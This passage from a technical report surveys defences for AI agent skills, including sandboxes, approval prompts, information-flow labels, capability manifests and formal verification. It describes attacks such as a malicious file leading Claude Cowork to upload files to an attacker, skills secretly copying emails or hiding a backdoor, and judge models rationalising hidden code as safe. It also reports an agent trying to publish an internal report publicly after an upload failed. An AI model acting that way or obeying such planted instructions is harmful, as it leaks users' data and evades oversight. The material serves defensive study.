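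The operating system can't enforce the last limit in the table, because it handles a payment and a page request alike, as network traffic. The service that carries out the action has to set that limit. A mail gateway can refuse every recipient but one, and a payment provider can cap the amount. Codex also requires approval whenever a connected tool labels an action as destructive, but this safeguard depends on the tool's author labelling actions honestly.

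### Harm through a permitted channel

The hardest harm to prevent is sending files the job normally handles to the wrong place through a channel the job requires. Claude Cowork had this problem. It has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of allowed network addresses included theirs. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the list, so it let the files through. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that also checks whose account a request uses. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as permission for everything that address can be used for.

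The email server postmark-mcp secretly copied users' emails to its developer. A list of allowed network destinations would not have stopped this, because the server had to reach Postmark, the service that delivered both the emails and the copies. A mail gateway that accepted only named recipients could have blocked the copies.

That works for invoice-report as long as there is one recipient. If the company later wants the skill to email every customer a statement, the gateway has to accept every customer's address. The skill could then send one customer's invoices to another without breaking any limit in the table.

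Other harms don't involve a wrong destination. *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026), a post for the security company HiddenLayer, gives the example of a skill that quietly adds an affiliate link to every recommendation, which earns the skill's author a commission. No limit on the files a skill can use or the addresses it can contact would catch this.

An agent's sandbox doesn't restrict commands that the user runs outside it. The ClawHavoc skills included instructions for Mac users to paste a command into the terminal. A sandbox with a strict network allowlist would block the command's download if the agent ran it, but not if the user pasted it into an ordinary terminal window.

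### Running thousands of skills in a sandbox

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an agent run 6,306 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com in isolated sandboxes without open internet access. In three runs, the agent tried to send data out in a way the researchers classed as theft. They also cite an earlier study that ran 4,287 suspicious skills in containers with decoy passwords and confirmed 157 as malicious.

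These studies used sandboxes to observe skills safely. They didn't compare the damage with and without a sandbox, so they can't show how much harm a sandbox prevents. The count of three skills that tried to steal data is probably too low, because most skills ran only once and a single session uses few of a skill's functions. About half the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so.

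The same study gives an idea of how many skills need careful limits. It found 397 that could both access credentials and send data out, and 628 that could access private data, read content from untrusted sources and send data out. The two counts may overlap. Most of these skills are probably harmless, since many useful skills need such a combination. The researchers' company, Metano Labs, built the scanner that produced the counts, and nobody outside the company evaluated it.

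### The defaults in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

The two best-documented coding agents have different default settings. The table is based on Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and describes both agents running on a user's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Writing files | Only in the current folder | Only in the current workspace, which includes temporary folders |
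| Protecting files from reading | Commands can read most of the computer unless the user blocks folders | Users can block chosen files |
| Network | The user approves each new site | Off |
| If the sandbox can't start | A warning, then commands run without it, unless the user has changed this setting | Not described |

Codex's defaults suit an unfamiliar skill better. The network is off, so a command can't upload the invoices even if it can read them. However, invoice-report also can't reach its style guide or the mail gateway until the user changes these defaults. Switching the network on gives commands unrestricted access, so to limit it the user also has to turn on a separate proxy and list the permitted addresses. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for the company's own staff, in which Codex can reach expected addresses but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

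In Claude Code, a user who turns on the sandbox should also block it from reading the home folder, except for the current project, because passwords and private keys are usually stored there. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that covering those tools and any MCP servers requires running all of Claude Code inside a container or similar enclosure.

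OpenClaw is harder to limit by tool. Janus and Simpson describe it as relying almost entirely on one general tool, exec, which runs shell commands. A list of permitted tools is little help there, because a skill that is allowed to use exec can attempt almost anything. Any useful limit has to come from the environment OpenClaw runs in.

Most of these limits apply to the whole agent, so all its skills share them. If another skill in the same session needs access to a public website, invoice-report gets that access too. A cautious user can run invoice-report in its own container, with only the invoices inside, and do other work elsewhere.

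Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Isolation can also keep out a company's own security software. For example, intrusion-detection software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to collect its logs afterwards. The skill format also doesn't require a skill to list what it needs, so Li and colleagues argue that users can't tell whether a given sandbox is adequate for it. Users may have to start with almost no access and see what the skill fails to do.

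### What the allowed-tools field does

The skill format's allowed-tools field looks like a way to set such limits. Suppose the header of invoice-report contains this line:

```
allowed-tools: Read
```

If a skill's `allowed-tools` field lists only a file-reading tool, the agent may read files without asking first. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines the field as a list of "pre-approved" tools and marks it as experimental. A reader could easily mistake the list for a limit, but in Claude Code every other tool remains available under the user's normal permission settings. The skill's author writes the list, and a longer list means less supervision.

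In Claude Code, the approval ends when the user sends the next message, but an agent can do a great deal before then. For a skill stored in a project folder, the approval doesn't begin until the user has agreed to trust that folder.

Claude Code also has a disallowed-tools field, which takes tools away from the agent until the user's next message. The skill's instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session, so a skill that gives up the shell for one turn can still influence the agent after the shell comes back. The field isn't part of the shared format, and uploading a skill that contains it to Claude's website causes an error. An author who wants a skill to work everywhere therefore can't include a tool restriction, though the skill can still request fewer permission prompts.

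Pandey and colleagues found allowed-tools in only 770 of the 6,061 skills whose headers they could read. In 304 of those, the list approved a kind of access that the skill didn't seem to need, which removes prompts for no benefit. The field also has no way to refer to passwords or other credentials. To actually restrict a tool, users have to add a deny rule to their own Claude Code settings, which blocks the tool for every skill.

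### Whether people read what they approve

Many agents handle risky actions by asking the user for approval. This works only if users read the requests, and many people stop reading after enough harmless ones, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and the rate was 97% in a later count. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably fine. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

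An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives more direct evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue lowered it, but most testers missed the danger even when fresh.

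The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans. In this mode a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, decides on most actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

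Adding a person to the classifier would hardly have helped, because the testers caught only six commands that it missed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone let 116 clearly dangerous commands through, so it can't replace limits enforced by the operating system.

Sandboxes reduce the number of permission prompts. Anthropic reports 84% fewer after it introduced a sandbox in Claude Code, because commands that stayed within its limits could run without approval. Users should then have more attention for each remaining prompt, though the experiment suggests that attention alone isn't enough. Some prompts also require knowledge the user doesn't have. Cowork is for people who may not be able to read shell commands, so Anthropic gave it fixed limits that don't depend on users judging commands.

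For invoice-report, one approval just before the email goes out would be more useful than a dozen approvals for reading files and running scripts. A finance manager can judge whether a report should go to a given address much better than whether a shell command is safe. The mail gateway should show the manager the actual recipient and attachment, because a summary written by the agent would be less reliable if the skill had influenced it.

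### Tracking where information came from

The limits described so far treat all data alike. Information-flow limits label data and track the labels as the agent works, so the system can allow an email with one attachment and refuse the same email with a different one.

One label lists who may see a piece of data. If the agent writes a text $y$ using the inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, only people who may see all the inputs may see the result:

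$$\mathrm{readers}(y) = \mathrm{readers}(x_1) \cap \cdots \cap \mathrm{readers}(x_n)$$

Suppose only the finance team and a customer called Northgate may see Northgate's invoice, and only the finance team and another customer, Eastmill, may see Eastmill's. Only the finance team may then see a report that uses both. If the skill tries to email that report to Northgate, the system refuses, even though Northgate is a permitted recipient for its own invoices. The mail gateway couldn't handle this case.

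A second label records whether outsiders could have influenced the data. The online style guide would count as untrusted, and so would anything the agent decides after reading it. The system can then require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as the user's request. An instruction hidden in the style guide could still spoil the report's formatting, but it couldn't redirect the email.

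These rules are strict because a language model mixes everything in its context. The system can't trace which input influenced which word, so it treats every word as influenced by every input. If the user asks the same agent to tell Northgate that the office is closed on Friday, the system will block the message, because the agent has also read Eastmill's invoice. It would also block a statement addressed to an address that appears only in an outside invoice, even if the address is correct.

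Starting a fresh session for each customer avoids some of these refusals. A separate helper agent can also read the untrusted text and return only a few fixed values, such as a date and an amount. Anthropic recognises this use of helpers but warns against trusting their output more just because it comes from inside the system. Somebody has to approve exceptions for the remaining cases, and approval fatigue returns if there are many. Somebody also has to label the data first, which most people have never done for their own files.

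Auto mode includes a looser version of the idea. Its classifier has rules about which kinds of information may go where, and checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything to it. It evaluates each action separately and doesn't track every piece of data, so it interferes less with ordinary work but can be wrong. It stopped a leak at Anthropic when an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Strict tracking would have blocked the attempt to publish without needing a judgment, but only if someone had labelled the report or its data as internal.

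## Checking a skill's behaviour against what it declares

It is easier to choose settings for a sandbox if the skill comes with a list of the access it needs, called a capability manifest. A manifest for invoice-report, the example skill, might contain these entries:

```
read files:     invoices/
write files:    output/
run program:    scripts/build_report.py
contact:        the style guide's address
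send email to:  the finance manager
```

The publisher writes the list of what a skill will do, so the list by itself is only a claim. Somebody else can check it by reading the skill's code and instructions or by recording what an agent does with the skill loaded. Checking whether the skill stays within its list is easier than deciding whether the skill is harmful. The user still has to decide whether the list is acceptable. A thief could openly list that the skill uploads invoices and pass the check, but a user who read the list could refuse the skill.

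### How Behavioral Integrity Verification works

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) compare the behaviour of almost 50,000 skills with what those skills declare. They work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI agents. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* explains the method in plainer language.

The method uses a fixed vocabulary of 29 capabilities in seven groups: network, files, running programs, environment variables (settings that often include API keys), encoding, credentials, and instruction-level threats, such as telling the agent to hide something from the user. Suppose a thief has added a line to build_report.py that uploads the invoices. The check would go roughly like this:

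1. A parser reads the structured fields in the skill's metadata, and a language model reads the description. They find that invoice-report declares reading and writing files. The model has to support each capability it reports with a quotation, and a filter discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the skill.
2. Program analysis examines the code. In Python it can follow data from one function to another, so it finds that the script reads the invoices and sends their contents out. In JavaScript and shell scripts it only matches patterns within one file, so it can miss an attack spread over several.
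3. A language model reads the instructions, again with quotations, and finds that they tell the agent to run a script and open a web page.
4. The software compares the two sets of capabilities.

If $D$ is the set of declared capabilities and $A$ the set that the code and instructions actually contain, the comparison gives two kinds of mismatch:

$$\text{undeclared} = A \setminus D \qquad\qquad \text{unused} = D \setminus A$$

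Here the undeclared capabilities are running a program and contacting the network. The honest version of invoice-report would have the same two, because it also runs a script and contacts the network to open the style guide. The two versions differ in a separate record of how data moves, where only the thief's version has a path from the invoice files to the network.

Unlike a language model's opinion, a fixed comparison isn't influenced by a plausible explanation. Wu and colleagues describe a real skill for editing presentations whose description mentioned only working with files. One line of a long JavaScript file contained encoded text that, when decoded and run, tried every 30 seconds to give an attacker control of the computer. Two language models that had the results of the comparison still rated the skill safe, and one of them reasoned that the skill needed to decode and run code to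 do its work. A fixed rule overrode them because the skill ran hidden code without declaring it. Among 44 real malicious skills, the full method caught 28, while the same language model working alone caught 14.

### What most of the mismatches are

Wu and colleagues ran the method on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026 and found 250,706 mismatches. They report that 80.0% of skills had at least one mismatch, or 91.0% when counting mismatches that their software couldn't group with similar ones. One likely reason the figures are so high is that authors write descriptions to help the model choose a skill, so an honest author has little reason to mention every file the skill opens.

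The researchers then sorted 163,754 of the mismatches by probable cause. Fifteen fixed rules settled 45.9% of the cases, and a language model settled the rest by looking at all of a skill's mismatches together. They attributed 81.1% to oversight, such as poor documentation or code left over from a template, and 18.9% to hostile intent. By skill, the results were:

- 5.0% had a combination of steps that could form an attack, such as reading a password and then sending it out. The researchers recommend a compulsory security review for these.
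- 16.8% had something less serious that a person should look at.
- 57.9% only needed better documentation. (Unit 42's post gives an older figure of 72.5%.)

The main conclusion, that most mismatches are innocent, is plausible, but the exact split is less certain because it depends heavily on the labelling rules. One rule labels every instruction-level threat as hijacking, so the finding that 96% of undeclared capabilities in that group were hostile is partly a result of the rule. Another labels a credential combined with an outgoing connection as theft. The analysis doesn't record where the data goes, so a skill that uses an API key to log in to its own service can look like one that steals the key.

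Two people checked 150 mismatches to see whether the evidence supported the claimed capability. They both reached an answer on 122, and the evidence supported the claim in 88% to 98% of those. Nobody checked the labels for intent against human judgement, so the study is good evidence that skills do things they don't mention, but much weaker evidence about why. It rates 8.8% of skills malicious, while Zhao and colleagues confirmed just under 1% in their own collection from ClawHub. Those 8.8% are best treated as skills to review.

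An attacker who knows the method can also evade it by declaring the capability the attack needs. The vocabulary has an entry for outgoing web requests but none for their destinations. If the description of invoice-report mentioned opening an online style guide, outgoing requests would count as declared, and so would an upload to the attacker's server. A manifest that names the permitted address, like the one above, doesn't have this weakness.

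### Profiles written by an independent assessor

Authors are not a reliable source for these lists. In their October 2026 study, Pandey and colleagues compared the 770 skills that used the allowed-tools field with what their files could do. The field was complete and accurate in only 166 (22%) and left out something the skill could do in 457 (59%). Studies of phone apps usually find instead that developers request more than they need, because the phone blocks anything an app hasn't requested. Nothing blocks a skill like this, so an author who leaves something out loses little. Authors on ClawHub filled in the field about twice as often as those on skillsmp.com, but 88% of their lists left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.com.

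Pandey and colleagues therefore propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor write the list. The assessor would inspect one exact version of the skill, produce a profile of its capabilities with the evidence for each and a note of what remains uncertain, and sign the profile so that a user could check who issued it and which files it describes. The paper includes a made-up profile of a skill that uploads a report. The profile lists running a shell command, reading the report, using an access token and contacting an outside service, and includes advice to check whether the destination is authorised. The researchers have not built or tested a system that produces such profiles.

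Their measurements suggest that a complete profile would be hard to produce. They looked for risks both by reading each skill's files and by running the skill in a sandbox, and the two methods often disagreed:

| Which method found a risk | Skills |
|---|---|
| Both | 978 |
| Only reading the files | 1,653 |
| Only running the skill | 708 |

Reading a skill's code can reveal parts that a short test run never reaches, while running the skill shows what data it actually moves. Some skills contained a setup script that changed the agent's permanent settings, but the test run never started the script because none of the skill's instructions mentioned it. Repeating a scan changed the verdict in about one case in six, mostly for borderline skills, so an assessor who signed a single scan as settled fact would be overstating the result.

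### Metere's levels and the approval of irreversible actions

Metere connects the manifest to the approval prompts that users tend to stop reading. In the design from May 2026, a skill has three parts:

$$\text{skill} = (M, \text{content}, \sigma)$$

The signature $\sigma$ covers both the manifest $M$ and the content, which is SKILL.md and the files it refers to. The manifest contains a secrecy label, the capabilities, the signer, a version number and a verification level. Each capability includes a specific target, as in contacting a particular host or deleting files in a particular folder.

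The agent's software treats an action as reversible if it can undo the action by itself. It can hold a change to a local file in memory and discard it, but it can't take back an email or a payment. How it handles irreversible actions depends on the skill's level:

| Level | What it means | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | No trusted signer has vouched for the skill's behaviour | A person approves each one |
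| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and states that its effects stay within the manifest | Those in the manifest go ahead without a prompt |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test in which the log matched what happened | As above, and the software keeps checking the log during use |
| Formal | A tool has also produced a proof that a computer can check | As for "tested" |

While invoice-report is unverified, somebody has to approve its monthly email. Once a trusted signer raises it to "declared", the email to the finance manager goes out without a prompt. The operator sets each signer's highest permitted level in advance. The agent can't raise a skill's level during a session, and if the skill changes, somebody has to verify it again.

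Metere's levels are meant to reduce approval fatigue. Prompts drop most at "declared", which depends on one signer's professional reputation and reading of the skill. An operator who wants test evidence first could keep the prompts until the skill reaches "tested".

The paper is also inconsistent about actions that aren't in the manifest. In one place the software refuses them, and in another a person may approve them. Refusing is safer, because otherwise a thief only needs one careless approval. But refusing also stops an honest author's skill from working if its manifest is incomplete.

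### A log that passes and a log that fails

For the "tested" level, Metere compares two lists after a run. One contains the changes that somebody observed in the files and services the agent could affect. The other contains the actions that the log records as approved and successfully carried out. Each entry consists of an operation $o$ and its target $t$, and the lists have to match one to one:

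$$\{(o, t)\}_{\text{observed}} = \{(o, t)\}_{\text{logged}}$$

Repeats count, so two identical emails need two entries in the log. Suppose invoice-report deletes last month's draft and then emails the new report. The company gets its observations from the drafts folder and from the mail gateway's own records:

| Action | July: logged | July: observed | August: logged | August: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
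| Delete the old draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Email the finance manager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Email an unknown address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The July run passes, but the August run fails because the gateway sent an email that isn't in the log. A run also fails if the log contains an email that never went out, or if the agent deleted a different file from the one in the log. Comparing the log with what was observed could also have exposed the secret copies that postmark-mcp sent, but only if the observations came from somewhere its developer didn't control, such as Postmark's delivery records.

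As Metere writes the criterion, the log side contains only irreversible actions, so the company has to leave out folders where the agent saves files reversibly. Otherwise, ordinary saves would count as faults.

A run can pass this comparison and still do harm. If the July report left out one customer's debts, the operation and the target would still match what the skill declared. Copying the invoices to a stranger's server changes nothing in the drafts folder or the mail records, so the comparison would not detect that either. Metere acknowledges both gaps.

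The criterion also tests the software around the skill more than the skill itself. In Metere's simulations, the agents' roles included deleting and overwriting files, and the software approved everything they asked for. If they destroyed every file, the run would still pass as long as the log listed each deletion. To find out whether a skill stays within its manifest, the tester also has to compare the log with the manifest.

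Metere reports two tests of the design. In the first, the software correctly classified all 27,000 simulated runs, four-fifths of which contained a deliberate fault. This mainly confirms that the program works as intended, because the criterion catches all four kinds of fault used by definition. In the second, language models wrote 4,816 harmful requests and 4,908 legitimate ones. The software caught 76.3% of the harmful requests and blocked none of the legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to requests that were not actually harmful, for instance because the model had refused to write one. Neither test used ordinary skills from a marketplace, so there is no evidence yet of how many prompts the levels would save or how many malicious skills would reach "tested".

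### What the formal methods prove

A formal proof can cover every possible run of a script, which no number of tests can do. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the analysis doesn't have to reach a verdict on every script.

Bhardwaj built SkillFortify, a tool that classifies a skill's access to eight kinds of resource, such as files, network and shell. Access to each has four levels: none, read, write and admin. The tool infers the levels from the operations it finds in the skill. For example, a web address implies at least read access to the network. Bhardwaj proves that if no inferred level is higher than the level the skill declares for that resource, none of the operations the tool found will exceed the declared access when the skill runs.

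The proof covers only operations that the tool finds, so it doesn't cover a command that a script builds from text fragments while running. The levels also don't name destinations, so a skill with permission to write to the network could write to any server. Bhardwaj has designed but not built a sandbox that would enforce the levels during use.

SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills in a test and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. Bhardwaj generated all 540 skills for the test and warns that real harmless skills, which often contact the network, would be harder to classify. The result also provides little evidence about the proof, because pattern matching alone would have caught the same 250 skills.

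Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out how a skill could reach the "formal" level. The method analyses the scripts but doesn't try to predict the model, which it treats as an opponent that might request anything. It has three layers:

1. Program analysis works out every effect that each script could have, without running it. Where it can't tell, it assumes that the script could do anything. All the effects have to be in the manifest.
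2. The software that carries out tool calls accepts only those whose capability is in the manifest. Other calls never reach the computer's files or network, whatever the model has read.
3. A search through the possible sessions up to a fixed length looks for one in which the log wouldn't match what happened.

Metere's example is a skill that fetches web pages and summarises them. Its manifest lists fetching pages from one site and reading a cache folder. The first layer finds that the script also writes to that folder. The operator can then declare the writing in the manifest or change the script.

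Together, the layers support the claim that no effect outside the manifest will occur. This claim holds for any model, so it remains valid if the model is replaced, whereas a test result might not. Metere's formal definition is stricter because it also counts requests that the software refuses. The layers can't stop a model from making such requests, so they don't establish the stricter claim.

The published software is also weaker than the theory. The theorem needs an analyser that never misses an effect, but the program searches scripts for text patterns and could miss an unusual way of contacting the network. Its search goes through the possible sessions one by one. Metere gives about 100 actions as a typical length to cover. With three capabilities in the manifest, and one more option for everything else, the number of possible sessions of that length is:

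$$4^{100} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$$

No computer could list every possible session. Metere suggests that listing them all is practical for sessions of up to about eight actions, and that operators can add stronger tools, such as the Z3 solver, for longer ones. The program is a working prototype that passes its 53 unit tests and comes with a demonstration skill. It doesn't yet provide the guarantee in the theorem.

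Neither method covers how a model will interpret the prose in SKILL.md, or whether the user wants a permitted action. A proof could establish that invoice-report emails nobody except the finance manager, but not that the report is accurate or that the agent won't send it before the invoices are complete.

Metere also claims that the method eliminates attacks in which two skills cooperate, because each is limited to its own manifest. The earlier shared-folder example contradicts this, because both skills could stay within their manifests while the agent publishes the customers' invoices.

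### What a signed statement about behaviour can contain

An assessor's signed statement about how invoice-report behaved in a check could look like this:

```
Files:        invoice-report 1.4, with the digest of the folder
Assessor:     name, signing key and date
Code check:   name and version of the analyser; no unlisted effects
Test runs:    300, using 60 sample sets of invoices
Model:        exact version of the model and of the agent software
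Permissions:  the five in the manifest, enforced by a sandbox
Result:       no unlisted actions; every log matched the observations
Not checked:  other models, other skills, a changed style guide
```

In $b \sim F(s, m, c, p, w)$, the publisher's signature covers only the files $s$. The assessor's statement also names the model $m$ and the permissions $p$, and describes the requests and documents that the assessor tried. The user's software could compare these details with the user's setup and ignore any result that doesn't apply. If the model changed, for example, the user could no longer rely on the 300 test runs, but the code check would still apply because it doesn't depend on the model.

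The number of runs matters too. If each run independently has a probability $q$ of containing an unlisted action, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is $(1-q)^{300}$. For $q = 0.01$ this is about 5%, so 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1% in similar conditions. Even at a rate just below 1%, a company that ran the skill once every working day could still see two such actions a year. The calculation also doesn't apply to code that waits for a certain date before acting.

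In Metere's design for the "formal" level, a skill comes with a signed bundle of evidence, and the user's software repeats the code checks when it loads the skill. If it gets a different result, the skill drops back to "declared", so a dishonest assessor can't simply invent the result of a code check. The user still has to trust the assessor's account of test runs, because a model may act differently the next time.

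*Harnessing Agent Skills* proposes two additions that would cover more than capabilities. One is a record of each real run, which links the skill to the decision to use it and to evidence of what happened. The other is a "verifiable skill contract", a set of criteria that something other than the agent checks. For invoice-report, one criterion could require the report's total to equal the sum of the invoices in the folder. Checking this would expose a report that left out a customer's debts, which checking capabilities can't do.

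A statement about one skill also doesn't cover the others on the same computer. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that an agent's hardware sign a list of the exact skills and tools available in each session, so that an outside service could confirm the agent had no others. It also recommends assessing the risk of the combination. For the company in the example, that means testing invoice-report together with the other skills its agent uses, and testing again when the company adds another.
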